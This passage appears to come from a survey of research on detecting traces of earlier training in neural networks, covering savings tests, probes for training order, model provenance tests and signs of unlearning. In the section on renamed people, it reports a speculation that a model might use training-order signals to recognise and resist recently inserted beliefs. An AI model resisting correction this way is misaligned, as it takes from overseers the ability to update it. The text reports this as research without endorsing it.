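Ger and Barak demonstrated this with two linear rank-1 recurrent networks. They gave both the same four visible overlaps but different invisible ones, including mu and uu. The outputs matched, even with noise added to the input, because the visible overlaps determine the output. When Ger and Barak then trained both networks on the filter task, the outputs diverged. One network's loss plateaued before falling, while the other's fell without a plateau. The ten overlap equations predicted both loss curves.

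Ger and Barak also describe the networks' hidden activity as indistinguishable, which is true of the coordinates p and q but not of the units themselves. The mean squared activity of the units also depends on uu and mu, as in the erf network, so someone recording from all the units could have told these two networks apart without training them further.

Learning can't reveal every hidden difference. Suppose we add 0.1 to mm and uu and subtract 0.1 from zz and vv. Every entry of G stays the same, because G contains only sums such as mm + zz. The rates of change of the invisible overlaps depend only on the visible overlaps and the loss slopes, so the shift never grows or shrinks, and the original and shifted networks will learn every task identically. But this shift is not a trace, because earlier training could not have produced it. It changes only zz + vv − mm − uu, which gradient flow conserves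 in a linear network.

A difference in learning curves also doesn't show that earlier training caused it. Ger and Barak, for example, set the overlaps of their two networks by hand rather than through training. To use learning curves as a test for earlier training, an experimenter needs networks that differ only in what they learned before.

### The savings test

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described savings in 1885: people relearn material they seem to have forgotten faster than they learned it the first time. The same test on neural networks needs three training histories:

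| Network | First phase | Second phase | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the history | Task A | Task B | Relearn A |
| Fresh control | None | Task B | Learn A |
| Other-task control | Task X | Task B | Learn A |

The second phase continues until the first network does no better on A than the fresh control. The experimenter then saves a copy of every network, resets the optimizers, trains all the networks on A with the same batches and learning rate, and counts the updates each needs to reach a fixed accuracy. If the fresh control needs 1,000 updates and the first network needs 860, the savings are 14%. The fresh control should train on B too, because B may teach something useful for A.

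The other-task control distinguishes a trace of A from the general benefits of earlier training. Almost any training on images teaches a network to detect edges, and almost any training can enlarge weights that began too small. Either effect could make the network learn A faster even if it had never been trained on A.

Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, show how much earlier training can affect later learning. They trained an ordinary convolutional network on ten tasks in sequence, each a yes-or-no question about synthetic objects, such as "is there a red object?" The network also kept practising the earlier tasks until its accuracy on all of them reached 95%. From the third task on, earlier learning increasingly helped the network learn new tasks faster. But the second task took longer to learn than the first, so earlier training can also slow learning.

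Davidson and Mozer found that the amount of training needed to bring an old task back to 95% accuracy fell roughly as a power law with the number of times the network had trained on it. They call this relearning savings. But each time the network returned to a task, it had also trained more on the other tasks, so their comparison can't isolate what the network kept from that one task.

The other-task control is stricter when X resembles A, because it then also accounts for the benefit of shared features. Training each network on both tasks at the end makes the test stricter still. If each group learns its own first task faster than the other group does, a general advantage in learning can't explain the result.

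A network that retains some ability on A can also reach the target sooner because it starts closer to it, even if it improves no faster. Neuroscientists distinguish better performance at the start of relearning from a faster rate of improvement. Both are effects of earlier training, but an ordinary accuracy test before retraining would already detect the better starting performance.

### Early evidence from image classifiers

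Ramasesh and colleagues looked for forgotten information in 2020 by putting linear probes on activations. They trained three kinds of image network on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five. Afterwards they fitted a linear classifier to the internal activations to see how well it could identify the first five classes:

| Accuracy on the first task | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
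| Before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| After the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| New linear classifier, after the second task | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Linear classifier on an untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

The results from the untrained networks show that a large set of activations isn't enough to make the classes easy to separate. But the trained networks may have learned features from the second task that also suit the first, as Hess and colleagues later objected. A network trained only on the second task would have tested that.

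Ramasesh and colleagues also retrained whole networks. Some networks trained for 90 epochs on one task, 90 on a second, and 90 on the first again. Others trained on the first task for all 270 epochs. When the networks that had switched tasks returned to the first one, their accuracy on it recovered quickly and then rose above that of the others, most clearly for ResNet. The quick recovery could be savings. But the higher final accuracy must have come from training on the second task, so that training may also explain some of the quick recovery.

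### A speech recogniser relearns German

Plantinga and colleagues ran the savings test with both controls. Their speech recognisers have 109.3 million parameters and were trained on about 1,000 hours of recordings per language. The networks with a history of German trained on it for 8,400 updates, then on French until they predicted the next word piece almost as accurately as networks trained only on French (93.6% against 93.7%). The other-task control began with English instead of German. Many training recipes lower the learning rate towards the end, which could preserve early learning simply by making later updates small. Plantinga and colleagues left that step out.

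All three groups then trained on German until they reached 70% accuracy. The networks that had begun with German needed 14.3% fewer updates than the French-only networks (95% interval 12.3% to 16.2%) and 12.8% fewer than the networks that had begun with English (10.9% to 14.8%). These figures imply that beginning with English saved less than 2%, so nearly all the savings depended on having learned German in particular. English is a demanding control because it shares features with German.

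To find out which part of the network mattered, Plantinga and colleagues exchanged blocks of layers between German-first and French-only networks. They briefly trained the connections around the exchanged layers on French, so that the parts would work together, and repeated the relearning test. Both networks in a pair went through this operation, so any general damage from it should largely cancel. The difference in relearning speed was smallest after they exchanged the first four of the encoder's twelve layers. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the difference disappeared or only shrank.)

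A longer first phase did not necessarily leave a larger trace. Plantinga and colleagues also measured how much the activations in those four layers still resembled the activations of networks trained only on the first language. In three of four language pairs, the resemblance peaked after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates on the first language and was slightly lower after 8,400. They did not report how the savings changed with the length of the first phase.

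### Savings for a single fact

A language model could relearn a fact faster just because it has seen the names involved or the form of the question. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, controlled for this with invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. Each fact had one of three histories:

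| History | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code, and another name whose element is zoridium |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium |

Every training run contained facts with different histories, so faster learning overall would not give the Learned facts an advantage. Zhou also rotated the histories between runs so that each fact had every history in at least one run. After this phase, the model trained on a stream of about 3,000 new facts with no reminders of the old ones. Zhou then retrained it on each old fact separately, starting each time from the same saved weights with a new optimizer.

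Zhou measured the log-odds of the right answer among eight possible ones, subtracted the value at the start of relearning, and averaged the gain after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. Over 192 facts set aside for the final test, Learned facts gained 0.177 nats more than Control facts, which multiplies the odds by about 1.19. The difference was 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162 in the three runs, and each run's 95% interval excluded zero.

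Practice at answering the question does not seem to explain this. Facts with the Wrong history had that practice too, but on average they gained 0.002 nats less than Control facts. However, an answer learned earlier can also interfere with the right one, which could have hidden a small benefit from practice.

The Learned history saved about 0.69 of an update. Facts the model had never seen took a median of 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach a probability of 0.9, so the saving was about 18% of the updates needed to learn from scratch. This figure is less precise than the 14% for German because the never-seen facts were a separate set and learning took only a few updates.

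Forgetting was only partial in this experiment. When relearning began, the Learned facts still led by about 0.4 nats, more than twice the savings. Zhou tried to remove the lead by training the model harder on wrong answers, but this only reduced it to about 0.09 nats and left the model unable to predict even its own training stream. Zhou therefore compared the gains of Learned and Control facts with similar starting values. The Learned facts still gained more, by 0.22 to 0.26 nats in the three runs. The lead alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the two groups may have had too few similar facts to be sure.

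Zhou originally planned to begin relearning once models with different histories gave practically the same answers. This meant a Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, of no more than 0.03. But two models with the same history and different random seeds were already 0.040 apart, and no one can expect models with different histories to match more closely than that. Anyone planning a savings test should measure the distance between same-history networks before deciding how closely the groups have to match.

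### Traces in motor cortex

Brain-computer interfaces let neuroscientists run something close to the A–B–A protocol on animals. *Learning alters neural activity to simultaneously support memory and action* (Losey, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) recorded about 90 neural units in the motor cortex of each of three monkeys. The researchers chose a formula, called a map, that turned this activity into cursor movement. The monkeys first used a familiar map A, then learned a new map B, then went back to A.

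The researchers knew both formulas, so they could take the activity from a trial with map A and calculate where map B would have moved the cursor. Under B, the monkeys' activity while using A would have moved the cursor towards the target better after they had learned B than before. This was true for 142 of the 172 targets that the monkeys had learned well. Random drift in the activity would not consistently improve performance under B. The effect was also no weaker in the sessions with the longest return to A, even after Losey and colleagues dropped the first 200 trials.

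The monkeys could still use map A well because most of the change was in patterns of activity that map A ignores. About 90 units control a cursor that moves in two dimensions, so many changes in activity have no effect on it. Like invisible overlaps, these patterns don't affect the output, but they are patterns of activity, so a recording shows them directly. Losey and colleagues expect the monkeys to start from a better position if map B returns. They did not bring map B back, so they could not say whether the monkeys would also improve faster.

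*Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories* (Sun, O'Shea and colleagues, 2022) reports another lasting change, in monkeys that learned to reach while a force pushed their arm sideways. Cortical activity just before a movement shifted by the same amount for every direction of reach. The shift remained after the force was removed and the monkeys' movements had returned to normal.

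Recurrent networks trained by ordinary gradient descent on a simulated version of the cursor task develop both kinds of trace, so such traces don't need a special mechanism for storing memories. In these simulations, undoing the weight changes from learning map B removes the trace of B. Networks with a larger trace of B also perform better as soon as B returns, but the size of the uniform shift does not predict this early performance.

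When the simulated networks receive a strong enough signal indicating which map is in use, they keep the activity for the two maps separate, and the trace of B in the activity for A shrinks. The signal also makes B harder to learn, but the networks forget almost nothing of what they learn about it. An experimenter who looked only at activity during the familiar task would therefore greatly underestimate how much of B the networks had kept.

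Simulations of reaching against a sideways force come closer to a full savings test. Forty recurrent networks learned to move a model arm against the force, then trained without it for 10,000 batches until their movements were normal again. When the force returned, their first errors were smaller than in the original training, and they improved faster. Networks that had first learned to resist the opposite force showed no savings, so the benefit depended on having learned the same force before.

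The simulations also tested whether the shift in activity before movement contributes to savings. Pushing the activity further in the direction of the shift made the first errors smaller when the force returned, and pushing it the other way reduced or removed the benefit. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it only concerns the smaller first errors, not the faster improvement that followed. Savings were more common in larger networks. About 80% of networks with 256 units showed them, but with fewer than 32 units the proportion could fall almost to chance.

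### What a relearning curve leaves open

A relearning curve does not show where a trace is. The two-weight networks (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) have the same product and the same a² + b², so they learn every new slope at exactly the same speed. Their learning curves therefore cannot show whether the large weight is next to the input or the output. Finding the location requires an intervention, such as exchanging layers in the speech recognisers, and even that only narrowed it down to a block of four layers. Zhou found savings for individual facts but did not identify any weights or activations that store them.

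A network that shows no savings may still contain a trace too small to measure. In the three-number network, training in two different orders left a difference in r that changed the speed of later learning by only 2%, about the margin of error in the German experiment. A test can also miss a trace if it first checks accuracy too late. The advantage of Zhou's Learned facts, measured as a difference in probability, peaked after about two updates and had nearly vanished by sixteen.

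Helpful and harmful effects of earlier training can also cancel. Suppose a network keeps features from task A that would cut relearning time by 10%, but training on task B left other changes that add the same amount. The network will then relearn A no faster than one never trained on A, even though its weights still carry a trace of A. With the right controls, fast relearning is good evidence that a model retains some of an earlier ability, but slow relearning is much weaker evidence that the ability is gone.

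## Probe a language model for the order in which it learned its data

Ger and Barak's probe sorts whole networks by their first task. One can also probe a single language model to try to find out which of its data it learned first. Each example is then a piece of data, such as a name, labeled with the stage of training at which the model saw it. One model can supply thousands of examples, so it doesn't need a twin. But the early and late data must not differ in any other respect, or the probe may detect that difference instead.

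### Six sets of renamed people

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, ran this experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They took 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string such as "sjdhf", so that nothing from the model's original training could identify the person. The training data were questions and answers about each person, such as when "sjdhf" was born. They divided the people into six sets of about 2,600 and fine-tuned the model on one set after another, for five epochs each, resetting the optimizer between sets.

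They then asked the model a kind of question it had not seen in fine-tuning, such as what "sjdhf" means, and recorded its activations just before the answer. They averaged these activations over the people in each set and projected the six averages onto a single direction. The averages lay in exactly the order in which the model had trained on the sets.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues computed the direction from the difference between the first and last sets, so those two were bound to end up far apart, but this did not fix the order of the four sets in between. Only two of the four training runs contributed to the direction, and in each of the other two, a random order of the six sets would be correct once in 720 times. A direction computed from the fifth and sixth sets alone also put the earlier sets in order. Directions computed from the first and second sets, or from the second and third,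 put a few neighbouring sets out of order.

The average activations for each set line up well, but those for individual people overlap heavily. To test whether activations could identify which set a person belonged to, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fitted logistic regression probes on 80% of the people in two sets and tested them on the other 20%. The probes distinguished the first set from the last with over 90% accuracy, but were less accurate on neighbouring sets, particularly the earliest ones.

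The experiment also worked on three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was about 85% with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Nobody has yet shown the effect in a model trained from scratch on ordered data.

In another experiment, the model learned about two sets of 8,000 people, one after the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then fine-tuned it to answer "A" or "B" when asked which stage a name came from. It was right for 79.8% of the names left out of this fine-tuning, compared with 50% for guessing. The model can therefore be taught to use information about training order in its answers, but it is unknown whether it ever does so without such training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues speculate that a model might use this information to recognise recently inserted beliefs and resist them.

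### What the direction measures

The order of the averages could reflect when the model first saw each set or when it last saw it. To find out which, Krasheninnikov and colleagues added a seventh training stage that repeated one of the six sets. That set's average moved to the recent end, so the direction does not mark first exposure. Sets that originally came after the repeated one sometimes moved with it, and their order reversed.

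A set's position along the direction also depends on how much training it received. Training on a set for fifteen epochs instead of five moved its average further towards the recent end. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a long stage followed by a very short one would appear in the wrong order. Someone who doesn't know how long each stage lasted therefore can't safely infer the order from these positions.

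Along the original direction, sets that the model had not yet seen lay at the opposite end from the most recent set. From the fourth stage on, the first set was indistinguishable from unseen sets along this direction. But a second direction, computed from the difference between seen and unseen sets, separated the first set from unseen sets and also put the seen sets in training order. Recency and familiarity may therefore be two aspects of the same signal.

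Most surprisingly, the training order was still detectable after 30 further epochs on all six sets shuffled together, six times as many updates as the original six stages combined. This phase resembles task C in the A/B→C protocol, because it treats early and late data alike. The probe's accuracy in telling the first set from the last fell from over 90% to about 63%, and from about 80% to 60% in a version with more natural names and sentences. These figures slightly overstate the probe's accuracy because they are the best results over several layers and token positions. Still, with about a thousand people in the test set, a probe at chance would rarely exceed 55%.

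Simple recency can't explain this, since by then the model had seen every set equally recently. The direction might instead reflect the average time since all of the model's encounters with a name. If so, the gap between the first and last sets would shrink to half its size after five mixed epochs and to a seventh after 30. But accuracy stayed mostly flat after the first few epochs, which doesn't fit this explanation very well either. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave the question open.

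They suggest that the signal lasts because a distinction that does not interfere with the task produces no gradient to remove it. Weight decay would have worked against the signal somewhat, since it shrinks weights whether or not the task needs them, but it was off in these experiments. Using it might not have changed much over a phase this short. At their learning rate of 0.00005, a typical weight decay of 0.1 would shrink a weight that receives no gradient by only about 7% over the roughly 15,000 mixed updates. Over 500,000 updates at a constant learning rate of 0.0003, the same weight decay would leave less than a millionth of that weight. The 63% is therefore weak evidence about what survives a long pretraining run.

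### Simpler explanations

The probe's accuracy fell to 50% in each of three checks. Shuffling the labels showed that the probe could not succeed just by fitting noise. Testing it on the original model, before any fine-tuning, showed that it could not tell the sets apart from the names alone. Testing it on a model trained on all six sets mixed together from the start showed that it could not use differences in content to tell them apart either.

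A harder objection is that the model may simply be more confident about names it saw recently. If it predicts recent data better, a probe for training order could be detecting prediction accuracy. The short post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* makes this plausible for the same model, Llama-3.2-1B. It fits a linear map from the activations at each token to the score the model gave that token before seeing it. In most later layers, the map explains over 60% of the variation in the score.

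Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested explanations of this kind by balancing the data. In the experiment with two sets, they divided the range of each suspect statistic into bins, then discarded people until every combination of bins held the same number from each set. A probe fitted on the remaining people could not use those statistics to tell the sets apart. They compared it with a probe fitted on a random subset of the same size, because losing data lowers accuracy by itself.

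| Statistics balanced | Effect beyond that of losing data |
|---|---|
| Size, maximum and shape of the activations | Clear at only two or three of the last ten token positions |
| Entropy and other statistics of the output scores | Clear at only two of the last ten positions |
| Probability and entropy of earlier tokens | Almost none at most positions |
| Uncertainty and variety of 20 sampled continuations | Several percentage points at most positions |

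The third row is closest to the quantity in the post, so prediction accuracy is unlikely to be the main explanation, but confidence seems to contribute a little. It might contribute more than the table suggests, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced each group of statistics separately and did not balance the people in the test set.

The signal is much weaker for individual pieces of training data. In a variant of the experiment, every person appeared in both stages, but with different questions in each, such as date of birth in the first and occupation in the second. A probe identified which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and this signal disappeared completely after mixed training. The lasting trace seems to belong to the name as a whole, so it would be of little help in determining which of two claims about the same person a model learned first.

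### Training order in a model's predictions

Language models tend to give slightly higher probability to text they saw later in training. This signal is too weak to date one document, but it can be clear when averaged over many. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use it in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. (A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing shows through the new.) They aim to let developers check whether someone else's model derives from theirs.

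The developer needs a record of the order in which the original model was trained on its data. The test samples sequences from that data, scores each by the probability the suspect model assigns to it, and computes the rank correlation between score and position in training. Subtracting an unrelated model's scores helps, because some texts are easier than others for any model to predict.

The test needs no twin network because the developer shuffled the data at random. Every order was equally likely, so if the suspect model is unrelated, any correlation with the actual order is due to chance. The p-value is therefore exact, whatever the data contain.

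The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1. At a correlation of 0.02, a test needs about 79,000 sequences of 64 tokens, or five million tokens in total, to reach a p-value of 10⁻⁸. A guess based on the same correlation would place a single document in the correct half of training only about 50.6% of the time.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models with public training data. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The three Pythia derivatives that were hardest to detect had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with about 3 for the originals. The test also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of one Pythia model, whose predictions matched the order of a different version of the training data from the one listed (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

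A model's predictions can still reflect the order of an early pass through the data after a great deal of later training. The final OLMo model had trained on 544 billion more tokens after its first epoch, yet its predictions still correlated with the order of that epoch (p < 10⁻¹⁰). The same was true of a later version, OLMo-1.7, which had trained on 2.3 trillion more tokens after its first epoch (p < 10⁻⁴). In small models trained for ten epochs, with the data reshuffled each time, many but not all of the earlier orders were detectable.

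These results come from real pretraining runs, so they are better evidence of persistence than the 30 mixed epochs. They also make it less certain that the signal for individual questions disappeared. Some of it may have remained, but too weak to detect without pooling far more examples.

If the suspect model returns only text, the developer can estimate token probabilities from its replies. Even one query per prediction gave low p-values. Working from already published text is harder. One method counts the phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data, but it needs at least several hundred thousand tokens. A more sensitive method retrains copies of the original model on a reshuffled final portion of the data, then checks whether the text is unusually probable under the original. In small models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001, but the method lost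 its power once the suspect model had trained on new documents amounting to 1% of the original training run.

Suzuki and colleagues also found that a classifier can distinguish the texts of two models that differ only in the order of their training data. The classifier needs labelled text from both models, however, so it cannot recover the order in which a single model saw its data.

A model's predictions can also reveal roughly when its training data end. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year? (2026)* estimates this from the verb tenses that a model associates with different years. Across 13 models, its estimates were off by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for an older method that measures how well a model predicts text from different periods.

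### Shared origins

An auditor without any training data can test whether two models began from the same weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the order of the hidden units, which a search for traces usually has to ignore. Random initialisation puts the units in no particular order, and ordinary training doesn't reorder them. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. The pairing is random if the models are unrelated, but in related models each unit tends to pair with the one in the same position.

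Among 21 models with the same architecture, the test found every related pair, including one where the second model had trained on 750 billion more tokens. It gave no false alarm for two models trained on the same data from different starting weights. Someone could defeat the test by shuffling a model's units, which does not change the model's output. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a version that pairs the units twice, using two different sets of activations, and checks whether the pairings agree. This version does not guarantee exact p-values, but its results looked like valid p-values on 141 unrelated pairs.

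*Transformers Are Born Biased* likewise finds that identical data in an identical order do not make the fingerprints of different starting weights converge.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model from the same family to infer which of two related models came first, since a shared origin alone does not reveal the order. If fine-tuning moves the weights of two children of one parent by equal distances at right angles to each other, the directions from the parent to the two children have a cosine of 0. From either child, the directions to the parent and to the other child are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.71. In any parent–child pair, the model with the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent. The rule can fail if the two fine-tuning runs changed the weights in similar ways, especially if the child changed much less than the third model.

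Li, Zeng and colleagues used the same idea to order successive checkpoints and, given the starting model, got the order right in all five chains they tried. If each checkpoint was trained on different data, the order of the checkpoints is also the order of the data. But this only works if someone saved and released the intermediate models.

Other tests use only a model's answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) selects multiple-choice questions on which the original model consistently gives an unusual wrong answer, and checks whether a suspect model gives the same one. The test assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model specifically to evade it.

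| Test | Access needed | Error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Ordered training data, and token probabilities or replies from the suspect | False positives at exactly the chosen rate; p above 10⁻⁸ for six of more than 40 related models |
| Order of units (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights of both models | False positives at exactly the chosen rate; none of 69 related pairs missed |
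| Parent or child (Li, Zeng and colleagues) | Weights of three related models | 4.7% of pairs the wrong way round |
| Unusual wrong answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Output scores of the original, text from the suspect | 12.2% of related pairs missed at a 1% false-positive rate |

Testing many possible parent models separately can produce many false positives. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models (2026)* controls the error rate for the whole list by returning a set of likely relatives. With two true relatives among 50 candidates and a permitted error rate of 5%, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average.

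### Signs of unlearning

Unlearning can leave traces other than remains of the deleted knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish original language models from versions that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. The classifiers were more than 90% accurate even on questions unrelated to the deleted material. Remains of the deleted knowledge can also show up as savings, or faster relearning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that minimal fine-tuning restores the original behaviour.

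The access this requires depends on the model and the unlearning method. One method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activations on the hazardous topics. On general-knowledge questions, a classifier given only the text of the answers was right 54% of the time for Zephyr-7B, close to chance, but 96% of the time for the larger Yi-34B. With activations from the end of the network, accuracy was generally above 90%. Accuracy also depended on the classifier's training examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, text-based accuracy on general questions was 79% when the classifier had trained on both hazardous and general questions, but 52% when it had trained on hazardous ones alone.

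Chen and colleagues found that some classifiers also work on models they were not trained on, so an auditor may not need the original version of the suspect model. But a classifier that separates unlearned models from their originals might respond to any extra training. Testing it on models with ordinary fine-tuning would show how often it mislabels them as unlearned. Unlearning was also the last stage of these models' training, so the results don't show whether its traces would survive another round.

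Finding out what a model has unlearned is harder without its weights. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, made versions of Llama-2 7B that had each unlearned the answer to one question, then tried to pick out that question from five candidates:

| Method | Access needed | Correct first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | None | 20% |
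| GPT-4 reads the model's answers | Text | 22.5% |
| Loss, best version | Token probabilities | 21–23% |
| Size of the gradient | Weights | 35–41% |
| Gradient in the LoRA matrices relative to the other weights | Weights, with the LoRA matrices separate | 99% |

The last method also found the right question among 2,878 candidates for 90% of the 30 models Deepak and colleagues tried. But they had used LoRA for the unlearning, with 600 epochs on a single question, so the added matrices contained little besides the change they were looking for. A developer can merge such matrices into the main weights before releasing a model, which makes the ratio impossible to compute, so the 35–41% from the plain gradient is probably a better guide to what an outsider could achieve.
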